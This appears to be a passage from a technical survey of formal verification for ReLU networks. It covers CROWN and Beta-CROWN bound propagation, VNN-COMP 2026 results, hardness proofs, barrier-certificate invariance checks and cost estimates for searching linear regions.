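### Substituting back to the input

For each unstable neuron, bound propagation keeps the triangle's upper side but uses only one lower line. In CROWN, a widely used version, a neuron with pre-activation s between l and u and output z has the bounds

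αs ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The lower line stays below the ReLU for every slope α in this range.

Adding a second layer to the two identical neurons gives a small example:

s₁ = x, s₂ = x, s₃ = z₁ − z₂, y = z₃, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

Here zᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ), and the true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts s₁, s₂ and s₃ between −1 and 1, so all three neurons are unstable. To find an upper bound on y, start at the output and work backwards:

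1. The coefficient of z₃ is positive, so use its upper line: y ≤ ½s₃ + ½.
2. Replace s₃ with its definition: y ≤ ½z₁ − ½z₂ + ½.
3. The coefficient of z₁ is positive, so use its upper line, z₁ ≤ ½(x + 1). The coefficient of z₂ is negative, so use its lower line, z₂ ≥ αx. This gives y ≤ ¾ + (¼ − ½α)x.
4. Maximise over the input range: y ≤ ¾ + |¼ − ½α|.

With many inputs, the last step is to apply the interval formula. In the example, the bound is 1 when α is 0 or 1, and ¾ when α is ½.

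Some earlier methods, such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. That is the best choice here, but Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and a similar method, DeepPoly, got better results by allowing the slopes to differ.

### The bound as a solution of the dual

The four steps amount to adding up constraints of the triangle LP, with these weights:

| Constraint | Weight |
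|---|---|
| z₃ ≤ ½s₃ + ½ | 1 |
| z₁ ≤ ½(x + 1) | ½ |
| z₂ ≥ x | ½α |
| z₂ ≥ 0 | ½(1 − α) |
| x ≤ 1 or −x ≤ 1, whichever cancels x | \|¼ − ½α\| |

The weighted sum also includes the equation s₃ = z₁ − z₂, with weight ½. The slope α only determines how neuron 2's weight of ½ is split between the triangle's two lower sides. No inequality has a negative weight, and every variable except y cancels, so the weights are a feasible solution to the LP's dual. Any such solution proves a valid bound, though not necessarily the best one. Salman and colleagues describe the same correspondence for networks of any depth, where back-substitution is a greedy way to solve either the relaxation or its dual.

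The best dual solution gives the LP's optimum. In the example, the optimum is ¾, because the point x = 0, z₁ = ½, z₂ = 0, s₃ = ½, z₃ = ¾ satisfies all the LP's constraints, and α = ½ proves that no feasible point does better.

Working in the dual makes it safe to stop early. If an ordinary simplex solver stops before finishing a maximisation, it has a feasible point whose value may be below the maximum, which proves nothing about the network. The dual simplex method gives valid bounds along the way, but it still needs a sequence of pivots.

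### Improving the slopes

Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can treat the slopes as parameters and adjust them by gradient descent, much as training adjusts weights. In the example, the bound falls at rate ½ as α rises from 0 to ½. Starting from α = 0, two gradient steps with step size ½ move α to ¼ and then ½, lowering the bound from 1 to ⅞ and then ¾. In a large network, automatic differentiation computes the gradients for all the slopes together.

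*Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced the LPs inside branch and bound with such gradient-tightened bounds, and reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

The same trade-off works outside neural networks. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies bound propagation to general non-linear optimisation. For each box of inputs, the solver takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the multipliers and keeps the best bound. This bound can be looser than that of a full LP relaxation, but the GPU handles many boxes per step. GEAR solved 421 of 505 test problems within three minutes each, and Gurobi solved 401. The approach helped more on highly non-linear problems with a small or moderate number of variables than on large structured ones.

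### Branching constraints as more multipliers

When branch and bound splits on a ReLU neuron with input s, an LP solver adds s ≥ 0 or s ≤ 0 as one more constraint. Basic bound propagation replaces the neuron's output with s or 0 but still maximises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the constraint.

Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 2 in the example and considers the branch where it is off. Then z₂ = 0 and x ≤ 0, and back-substitution gives

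y ≤ ¾ + ¼x.

Over the full range of x, this reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1, where neuron 2 would be on. The split has made the bound worse than the earlier ¾.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, correct this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. On this branch −x is never negative, so adding β(−x) to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

y ≤ ¾ + (¼ − β)x.

Setting β = ¼ brings the maximum back to ¾. In a deeper network, the verifier adds the β term when back-substitution reaches the split neuron's pre-activation, and carries it back to the input along with the other terms. Gradient steps adjust α and β together.

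The multipliers can also show that a branch is empty. In the three-neuron network, the impossible pattern (on, on, off) requires x₁, x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂ + 1) all to be non-negative. Adding β times each of them to any upper bound on the output changes it by

βx₁ + βx₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = −β.

The verifier can therefore make the bound as low as it needs to, and it can discard the branch once the bound drops below the forbidden outputs. The multipliers are β times the Farkas certificate (1, 1, 1). Wang and colleagues explain that without such multipliers, bound propagation fails to detect many empty branches, and a verifier that must always reach an answer needs computationally intensive extra checks.

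On a common benchmark of small colour images, the method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with LPs. Extra inequalities that tighten the triangle relaxation can be added in the same way, each with its own multiplier.

### Which bounds are held fixed?

With the best α and β, Wang and colleagues' bound equals the optimum of the triangle LP with the split constraints, if both use the same neuron bounds l and u. If the slopes α are also fixed, optimizing β can at best reach the optimum of a weaker LP, which has one lower line per neuron instead of the triangle's two lower sides. If l and u can change, bound propagation can give a tighter bound than an LP that keeps their old values.

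In the example, interval arithmetic gave s₃ a range of −1 to 1. Back-substitution from s₃ with slope ½ narrows that range to between −½ and ½. Neuron 3's upper line is then ½(s₃ + ½), and the bound on y drops from ¾ to ½.

Updating the neuron bounds matters even more after the split. On the branch with x ≤ 0, neuron 1's pre-activation is at most x + β(−x), which is 0 when β = 1. Neuron 1 is therefore off as well, and the bound on y is 0. On the other branch, neuron 1 is on by the same argument, so z₁ and z₂ cancel and the bound is again 0. With the original neuron bounds, even an exact LP solver would have left the bound on y at ¾ on both branches.

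Wang and colleagues generally get tighter results than typical LP verifiers, which hold the neuron bounds fixed, because they optimise those bounds along with the output bound. An LP verifier that solved two new LPs per neuron after every split would get bounds at least as tight, but it would need more computation, again solving 800 LPs per branch in the network with five hidden layers.

### What the competition's tools use

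According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), bound propagation tools have won every recent edition of the field's annual competition. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above with branch and bound on a GPU, won in 2021 and 2025. Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third in 2025.

It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, conclude that the best tools use bound propagation on GPUs within branch and bound. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. The tools' own descriptions show that several of them still call a solver:

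| Place | Tool | Score | Main method | Solver use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | Bound propagation | Mixed-integer programs for smaller networks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | Bound propagation and several other methods | Mixed-integer programs |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | Zonotopes | None mentioned |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | SAT-style search with bound propagation | LPs, with Gurobi |
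| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes | LPs in batches, with HiGHS |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | Star sets | LPs, with GLPK |

Zonotopes are symmetric polytopes that a program can pass through a layer with little computation. Vibecheck's developers, who also work on nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The total scores hide how much the benchmarks differ. These are the numbers of properties that four of the tools proved:

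| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller approximation (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| Aircraft maintenance (Collins RUL) | 400–800 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 418 | 387 | 390 | 262 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 1–308 | 194 | 163 | 121 | 22 |
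| Images (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 127 | 88 | 104 | – |
| Images (VGGNet16) | about 150,000 | 18 | 15 | 15 | – |

A dash means the tool did not enter or solved nothing. On the first three benchmarks, nnenum, which uses LPs, did as well as any other tool. It fell far behind on NN4Sys, whose networks have up to 37 million parameters, and it has no results on the two image benchmarks. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the LPs, because nnenum ran on a CPU and the other three tools ran on a GPU.

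Bound propagation also needs branching. SuperSimple, a minimal entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and optimised slopes, without branching. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The lack of branching explains only part of this gap, because SuperSimple also ran on a CPU and produced results on only 17 benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, which both tools entered, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

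The winning method, α,β-CROWN, also leaves some properties unresolved. For a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be robust, the organisers first ran it on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994, including 14% of the properties for one network. The organisers then chose 60 instances, many of them hard, for the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

### Small linear programs over the inputs

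The LPs that bound propagation replaces take a lot of computation to solve because they have variables for every neuron. Two methods from 2026 use bound propagation to handle the neurons and solve LPs whose only variables are the network's inputs.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses LP solvers to split the input space along slanted lines. Its example is the max function on the unit square, where the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Splitting the square into smaller boxes never proves the bound of 1, because the neuron switches along the diagonal. It is still unstable in a box of side ε at the corner (1, 1), where the bound is 1 + ε/2. One cut along the diagonal makes the neuron stable on both sides and proves the bound of 1. An LP checks whether each side of a cut is non-empty and finds the new input bounds.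 Its size depends on the number of inputs and cuts. On the ACAS Xu networks, this method needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that splits boxes.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Fit-LRP*, change only the last step of bound propagation. To prove that a function f is negative on a region, back-substitution first produces a bound f(x) ≤ a·x + c over a box that contains the region. The usual last step maximises a·x + c over the box, but if the region has slanted sides, the maximum may lie at a corner outside it. Fit-LRP maximises over the region itself:

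1. Divide the region into K convex polytopes, with K = 1 if it is already convex.
2. For each polytope, solve an LP that maximises a·x + c over the part of it inside the box, and take the largest answer.
3. If none of the LPs has a feasible point, discard the box. If the largest answer is negative, the property holds there.
4. Otherwise, evaluate f at the best point. If f is not negative there, the point is a counterexample. If it is negative, halve the box along its longest side and repeat.

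In a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables, the box gave a bound of +23.1 for some speed limits. The LPs gave −0.82, which proved those limits without splitting.

The two harder problems concern a robot arm with four state variables and an epidemic model with eight. In each, a ReLU network serves as a Lyapunov function, which must decrease as the system moves. The regions are the network's cells, 3,068 for the arm and 2,710 for the epidemic. The decrease condition does not apply at the equilibrium, so Yarbrough and colleagues cut a tiny cube around it out of the cells. This leaves some cells non-convex, and those cells may need several LPs.

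The baseline is α,β-CROWN with Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition that uses linear constraints to tighten bounds. For a single constraint, Clip-and-Verify needs only one multiplier and finds its best value exactly. It handles several constraints one at a time, which is fast but gives a looser bound.

| Verifier | Arm: branches | Arm: time | Epidemic: branches | Epidemic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
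| α,β-CROWN on a GPU, whole domain | 56.5 million | 27,205 s | 127.3 million | 25,665 s |
| α,β-CROWN on one CPU core, cell by cell | 303,942 | 9,701 s | 474,538 | 6,078 s |
| The same, with LPs for the final bound | 167,795 | 8,806 s | 366,869 | 5,791 s |
| Fit-LRP with simple branching | 135,290 | 8,253 s | 38,356 | 4,178 s |

On one CPU core, Fit-LRP was 3.3 times as fast as the GPU run for the arm and 6.1 times as fast for the epidemic. Most of that gain comes from working cell by cell, because inside a cell the Lyapunov function has a known linear formula and only the system's motion needs a relaxation. Working this way on one core without any LPs, α,β-CROWN was already 2.8 and 4.2 times as fast as the GPU run. The second and third rows differ only in how they maximise the final bound. Using LPs for that step removed 45% of the branches for the arm and 23% for the epidemic, but saved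 only 9% and 5% of the time.

The LPs helped much more on the hardest cells. In one cell of the arm, where the property holds by a margin of 0.000053, they cut the number of branches from 36,372 to 1,890 and the verification time from 103 seconds to 10.4. When many cores share the cells, a cell like this can determine when the whole run finishes. With 64 cores, Fit-LRP verified the epidemic model in 81 seconds.

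The GPU was still far faster per branch, averaging about 0.5 milliseconds on the arm and 0.2 milliseconds on the epidemic, while Fit-LRP averaged 61 and 109. It took longer overall because it had to process about 400 times as many branches on the arm and 3,300 times as many on the epidemic.

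## Which subproblems are not linear programs?

Linear programming can fail to settle a verification problem because the problem splits into too many LPs to solve, even if each is easy, or because it contains a curved function that no LP can express. Better bounds and fewer cells help with the first difficulty, but the second needs a different kind of solver.

### Why verification is NP-hard

For a fixed activation pattern, solving an LP determines in polynomial time whether the cell contains a counterexample. Anyone who knows the right pattern can therefore check it quickly, which places the search for a counterexample in NP. Finding the pattern is the hard part. Katz and colleagues prove that the search is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

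Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where a negated variable enters as 1 − x. If all three entries are 0, y is 0. If at least one entry is 1, the ReLU outputs zero and y is 1, however many entries are true. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" the formula becomes 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which among true-or-false inputs is 0 only at (0, 0, 1). The output layer adds up the clauses, and the property forbids a total equal to the number of clauses. A counterexample is then a satisfying assignment.

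The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the property also has to force each one to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues add the output ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because the output is 0 at x = ½, which the constraint allows. Using x − ReLU(2x − 1) instead repairs the proof. It equals x up to ½ and 1 − x after that, so requiring it to be zero leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. One hidden layer is enough for the whole construction.

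With 50 variables, the answer could be at any of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners of the input cube. A single LP cannot restrict the search to those corners, because its feasible set is convex.

### Counting the cells

The running time of a cell-by-cell search depends on the number of cells, so it would help to know that number in advance. Stargalla and colleagues proved in 2025 that computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and under all six definitions of a linear region.

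The proof links cells to graphs. Each vertex of a graph gets an input, and each edge between vertices u and v gets a neuron with pre-activation xᵤ − xᵥ. The neuron's state shows which end of the edge has the larger value, so each full-dimensional cell corresponds to a way of directing every edge from larger to smaller value, which can never form a cycle. For a triangle, the neurons x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ allow eight patterns, but only six have full-dimensional cells, one for each ordering of the inputs. The other two would need x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ or the reverse. An LP can quickly rule out either pattern, but counting the cycle-free ways to direct a general graph's edges is #P-hard.

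Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is easier. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can do this without an LP by grouping the neurons that switch between active and inactive at the same hyperplane and checking whether their changes in slope cancel. They cancel in ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁ and so has only one region.

With two hidden layers, the question is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. Stargalla and colleagues build a network of the form

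f(x) = ReLU(ε − penalties),

with one penalty for each clause that x fails and another for each input that is not 0 or 1. At a satisfying assignment, the penalties vanish and the output is ε. If no satisfying assignment exists, the output is zero everywhere and there is only one region. The penalty on fractional inputs is essential. For instance, the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" cannot all hold, but at x₁ = x₂ = ½ the entries of each clause add up to 1, so no clause adds a penalty.

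This construction also affects how hard it is to check that two networks compute the same function, which a developer might want to do after compressing one. The check takes polynomial time if both networks have one hidden layer, but it is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more, which means it is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment.

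Estimating the number of regions is also hard. From a formula with n variables and k satisfying assignments, Stargalla and colleagues can build a network with three hidden layers and exactly 1 + k·2ⁿ regions, under one of the definitions. An unsatisfiable formula gives one region and any other gives at least 2ⁿ + 1, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor slightly smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

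They also show that, for networks with n inputs and at least two hidden layers, no algorithm can count the regions in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis was that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the bound.

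The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold after its refutation. The refutation also does not automatically give a faster verifier, because rewriting a verification problem as 3-SAT can take far more variables than the network has neurons. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables may therefore still be exponential in the number of neurons.

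### Where boundary cells meet

Barrier certificates bring a second source of large numbers. The set where B(x) ≥ 0 can have a corner where several boundary cells meet, and the motion there has to suit the shape of the corner. The 2023 condition of Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, which SEEV also uses, therefore covers combinations of boundary cells as well as single cells. To find out whether cells 1 to r share a point of the boundary, a program solves the LP

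find x such that A₁x ≤ d₁, …, Aᵣx ≤ dᵣ and p₁·x + q₁ = 0.

One output equation is enough, because the cells' formulas agree wherever the cells meet.

Each test is easy, but Ren and colleagues point out that r cells with a common point have 2ʳ − 1 non-empty combinations. If three neurons switch at the same point, eight cells can meet there, which gives 255 combinations. With five neurons, 32 cells can meet, which gives more than four billion. Many of these combinations have the same intersection, though. If k neurons' boundaries cross in general position, an intersection is determined by whether each pre-activation is positive, negative or zero, so there are only 3ᵏ intersections, or 243 for five neurons. Listing intersections this way avoids the doubly exponential growth in combinations, but the number of intersections is still exponential in k.

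Zhang and colleagues reduce the work in SEEV by trying simpler tests first. For example, an intersection needs no further check if its states already move inwards without any control input. Checking intersections took no measurable time on three of their four systems and up to about a quarter of the total time on the fourth.

Ren and colleagues remove the combinations by replacing the Bouligand tangent cone, used in the 2023 condition, with the Clarke tangent cone. A tangent cone describes the directions in which a state on the boundary may move. The Bouligand cone contains the directions that lead from the state into the set or along its edge, and the Clarke cone contains only those that are also allowed at nearby points of the set.

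The Bouligand and Clarke cones differ at the point (½, 0) in the three-neuron network. The output y is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 just above this point and 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 just below it. A state that moves from the point in the direction (−3, 4) enters the upper cell, where y rises at the rate 2·(−3) + 2·4 = 2, so the Bouligand cone contains this direction. The Clarke cone excludes it because, from a boundary point slightly lower down, the same direction changes y at the rate 2·(−3) + 4 = −2 and the state leaves the set.

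Checked over the whole boundary, both cones give the same result. If the motion f is continuous, states near the corner move in almost the same direction as the corner state. So if that direction is bad for the neighbours, the Bouligand condition fails there, even if it holds at the corner. Ren and colleagues take the full equivalence from a known theorem, which requires f to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that f cannot change arbitrarily fast near any point.

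The advantage of the Clarke cone is its simple form. At a corner, it contains a direction v exactly when pᵢ·v ≥ 0 for every boundary cell i that meets there, counting only cells whose zero slice has dimension n − 1. The Bouligand cone requires v to suit at least one of the cells, so its shape depends on which cells meet. Because the Clarke condition says "every", a verifier can check each cell separately. The set is invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it, exactly when each of these boundary cells satisfies

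p·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x in the cell with p·x + q = 0.

Ten cells that share a point now need ten checks instead of up to 1,023. A failed check also disproves invariance, which was not true of the 2023 method. That method's condition for a single cell applies only to the cell's interior, but an optimisation solver has to include the edges. The solver therefore also checks cells that the zero level only touches at a corner, where a failure does not disprove invariance.

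The shortcut works only when the motion is fixed. A control barrier function requires the controller to have a suitable input at every point, and checking the cells separately can miss points where it has none, so the intersections must still be checked. For example, take B(x) = x₂ − |x₁|, which a ReLU network can compute, with motion ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = −½, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1. Both cells pass, because B rises at rate ½ with u = −1 on the right-hand cell and with u = 1 on the left-hand cell. But at the origin, where the cells meet, B falls at rate ½ + |u| whatever the controller chooses.

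### The invariance check inside one cell

For fixed motion, each boundary cell leaves one optimisation problem:

minimise p·f(x) subject to Ax ≤ d and p·x + q = 0.

The constraints are always linear, so the objective decides what kind of problem it is. If f is linear, the problem is an LP. In the three-neuron network with f(x) = x, it is so simple that it needs no solver, because p·f(x) is p·x, which equals −q everywhere on the zero level:

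| Boundary cell | Output | p·f(x) on the zero level |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| on, off, on | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| off, on, on | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| on, off, off | x₁ − 2 | 2 |
| off, on, off | x₂ − 2 | 2 |

All five cells pass, so no trajectory that starts with y ≥ 0 ever reaches a negative output.

If the states rotate about the origin instead, with f(x) = (−x₂, x₁), the objective in the all-on cell is 2x₁ − 2x₂. Its minimum on the segment from (0, ½) to (½, 0) is −1, at (0, ½). A state at that point moves left, which lowers y, so the set is not invariant.

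A free control input does not always make the problem harder. Suppose the motion is f(x) + g(x)u, with each control input between −1 and 1. The best choice of u adds the absolute values of the entries of p·g(x) to the objective. If f and g are linear, minimising this objective is still an LP, with one extra variable for each absolute value. If the inputs have no limits and g is a constant matrix G, a cell with p·G ≠ 0 passes automatically, because a large enough input can push the state inwards. The intersections still need their own checks, as the origin did in the last example.

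When f is not linear, the minimum may be hard to find. Consider

ẋ₁ = 4x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = 0.1 − 0.4x₁.

In the all-on cell, the objective is 8x₁x₂ + 0.2 − 0.8x₁. Along the zero level, it rises from 0.2 at (0, ½) to more than 0.5, then falls to −0.2 at (½, 0). A solver that moves downhill from a starting point with x₁ below 0.2 stops at (0, ½) and returns 0.2, even though the certificate fails at (½, 0).

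A proof therefore needs a solver that covers the whole slice. Ren and colleagues ask whether any x on the slice satisfies p·f(x) < 0 and pass this question to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For polynomial motion, Z3 can decide it exactly. For motion with functions such as sines and exponentials, they use dReal, which allows a numerical error δ that the user sets. The possible answers prove different things:

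| Method | Answer | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| LP solver, linear f | Minimum of zero or more | The cell passes |
| LP solver, linear f | Negative or unbounded minimum | The set is not invariant |
| Local non-linear optimiser | Negative value at a feasible point | The set is not invariant |
| Local non-linear optimiser | Local minimum of zero or more | Nothing |
| Z3, polynomial f | Unsatisfiable | The cell passes |
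| Z3, polynomial f | Satisfiable | The set is not invariant |
| dReal | Unsatisfiable | The cell passes |
| dReal | δ-satisfiable | Nothing about the original question |

"δ-satisfiable" means that the constraints have a solution once they are loosened by δ. The violation may be real or may result only from the loosening. A smaller δ takes more computation but can settle which it is, unless the true minimum is exactly zero. That happens when states move along the boundary, and dReal may then return "δ-satisfiable" for every δ.

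Ren and colleagues run the local optimiser first, because a single negative value is enough to reject a certificate. They call dReal only if every cell seems to pass. Dividing the problem into cells beforehand saves a lot of time. When Zhang and colleagues gave dReal and Z3 whole certificates, both solvers ran for more than three hours on every problem they could handle, including one with two inputs that SEEV verified in 2.5 seconds.

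Checks against the initial and unsafe sets follow the same pattern. If the initial set is a ball, the point of each slice nearest to the ball's centre can be found by solving a convex quadratic program. If the unsafe set is everything outside a ball, the check needs the farthest point instead. Maximising a distance is not a convex problem, so a local solver can stop at a corner that is not the farthest from the centre.

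### Distance to the boundary

A robustness check often asks for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision. For each cell, Xu and colleagues solve a convex problem that finds the point nearest to the original input on the other side of the decision boundary. The type of convex problem depends on how they measure distance.

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input. To minimise it, add a variable t and solve the LP

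minimise t subject to −t ≤ xᵢ − aᵢ ≤ t for every input i,

together with the inequalities of the cell and of the other class. The L1 distance is the sum of all the changes. It needs a separate variable tᵢ for each input, and the LP minimises their sum. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Its square is a sum of squares, so minimising it is a quadratic program, which is convex and has efficient solvers of its own.

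For the three-neuron network and the input (1, 1), where y = 3, the nearest points with y ≤ 0 are:

| Distance | Problem | Smallest change | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | LP | ¾ | (¼, ¼) |
| L1 | LP | 1½ | Any point from (½, 0) to (0, ½) |
| L2 | Quadratic program | about 1.06 | (¼, ¼) |

Xu and colleagues start in the cell that contains the original input and shrink the search region whenever they find a closer point. With the L∞ distance, the first LP limits the search to the square where both inputs lie between ¼ and 1¾. All three neurons are on throughout that square, so the search ends after one cell. With the L2 distance, the square extends slightly below zero in both inputs, and the search has to cover three more cells. The search region is a box for every distance, which keeps the tests for neighbouring cells linear. A network with many inputs may still have too many cells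 to search within the final distance.

A classifier with several classes usually converts its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. Xu and colleagues look for the input in a cell that makes the true class least probable. This is not a convex problem, because it means maximising a convex function, a sum of exponentials of linear functions. They conclude that convexity guarantees the optimum, but it does so only for minimisation. For example, suppose the true class has output 0 and its two rivals have outputs x and −x, with x between −1 and 2. The probability of the true class has a local minimum of 0.24 at x = −1, but its global minimum is 0.12 at x = 2. Checking whether the predicted class can change is easier, since it takes only one LP per rival class.

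### Smooth activations

A network that uses a smooth activation such as tanh or the sigmoid instead of ReLU has no cells on which it is linear. Tanh is curved on every interval, so no finite set of linear pieces can match it exactly. An LP can only enclose the curve between straight lines, which is a relaxation.

Splitting a neuron's range makes the enclosure tighter. On an interval of width 1, the curve is at most 0.1 from the straight line through its end points. Dividing the interval into ten equal parts reduces this bound to 0.001, because the error bound is proportional to the square of the width. A property that holds with some margin may need only finitely many splits, but one that holds exactly at the limit may never be proved this way. With ReLUs, splitting every neuron once leaves no error.

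If a barrier certificate B is smooth and its gradient is never zero on the boundary B(x) = 0, the boundary has no corners, and the set is invariant exactly when ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point. There are no cells or intersections to list, but the constraint B(x) = 0 is curved, so the problem is non-linear even when f is linear. Ren and colleagues note that some earlier work applied this condition to ReLU certificates by choosing a value for the ReLU's slope at zero, which is not valid because the theorem requires a continuous derivative.

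General solvers such as dReal accept smooth networks directly, but according to Zhang and colleagues, these solvers typically handle only small networks or systems with up to three state variables. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described exact verification of control barrier functions without ReLUs as an open problem. Networks with other piecewise-linear activations can still be divided into cells where the subproblems are LPs. One such activation is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

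### Problem classes and suitable methods

| Subproblem | Problem class | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a pattern occur, is a row redundant, or does the zero level cross a cell? | LP | Simplex method |
| Largest output on one cell | LP | Simplex method |
| Does the property hold over all patterns? | NP-hard to find a counterexample | Branch and bound |
| How many cells are there? | #P-hard | Enumeration, with few inputs |
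| Do two deep ReLU networks compute the same function? | coNP-complete | Branch and bound on their difference |
| Do r boundary cells share a boundary point? | LP, with up to 2ʳ − 1 combinations | Check cells separately if the motion is fixed; otherwise list intersections |
| Invariance check, linear motion | LP per cell | Simplex method |
| Invariance check, polynomial motion | Polynomial, often non-convex | Local optimiser to refute, Z3 or dReal to prove |
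| Invariance check, other non-linear motion | Non-linear, often non-convex | Local optimiser to refute, dReal to prove |
| Nearest boundary point, L1 or L∞ | LP per cell | Simplex method with a shrinking box |
| Nearest boundary point, L2 | Convex quadratic program per cell | Quadratic programming solver with a shrinking box |
| Lowest softmax probability, three or more classes | Maximisation of a convex function | Branch and bound, or a list of corners if there are few |
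| Property of a network with smooth activations | Non-linear, with no finite set of linear cells | Relaxation with splitting, or dReal for small networks |

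## When is a general simplex solver fast enough?

An ordinary simplex solver takes a small fraction of a millisecond on an LP with three variables and 96 constraints. A search over cells can still take hours, because it may solve millions of them. Its running time is roughly

cells visited × LPs per cell × time per LP.

### Three inputs and 96 neurons

A single hidden layer of 96 neurons divides three-dimensional space into at most 1 + 96 + 4,560 + 142,880 = 147,537 cells. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate Nⁿ/n! for N neurons and n inputs, which gives 147,456. Each cell needs one margin LP and one redundancy LP for each of its 96 rows, or 97 LPs in total. The table assumes that each LP takes 0.1 milliseconds on one core.

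| Search | Cells | LPs per cell | Total LPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell, one LP per row | 147,537 | 97 | 14.3 million | 24 minutes |
| Every cell, facets found without LPs | 147,537 | about 1 | 0.15 million | 15 seconds, plus finding the facets |
| Boundary cells only, one facet LP per row | 2,584 | 97 | 0.25 million | 25 seconds |

The 2,584 boundary cells come from Ren and colleagues' barrier certificate with this architecture. Their program, which also runs a dimension test on each pattern, took 416 seconds to find them.

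A faster solver reduces the time per LP but not the number of LPs. A solver ten times as fast would finish the full search in 2.4 minutes, still much longer than the slower solver takes to visit only the boundary cells. With six inputs, the same 96 neurons allow about 992 million cells. The slower solver would take 28 hours to solve one LP per cell and 111 days to solve 97 per cell.

The estimate Nⁿ/n! can be far too high for a trained network on a limited input set, so a short trial run is a better guide. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 300 neurons, the formula gives 20 billion cells, but Yarbrough and colleagues counted 39,835 in the region they searched.

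### Does the model match measured times?

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* solves at most one redundancy LP per row, so multiplying cells by neurons gives a rough upper limit on its LPs. Yarbrough and colleagues timed it on networks of very different sizes, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Cells | Model, at 0.1 ms per LP | RPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 15 s | 2.7 s |
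| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 150 s | 97.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 1,195 s | 350.2 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 9.4 s | 3.8 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 8.3 hours | over 1 hour |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 91 hours | over 1 hour |

The model overestimates the four completed runs by a factor of 1.5 to 5.6. One likely reason is that RPM first compares rows with a box around the cell, which can identify up to 90% of the redundant rows. RPM's developers also tried following rays, but this did not improve performance in their tests.

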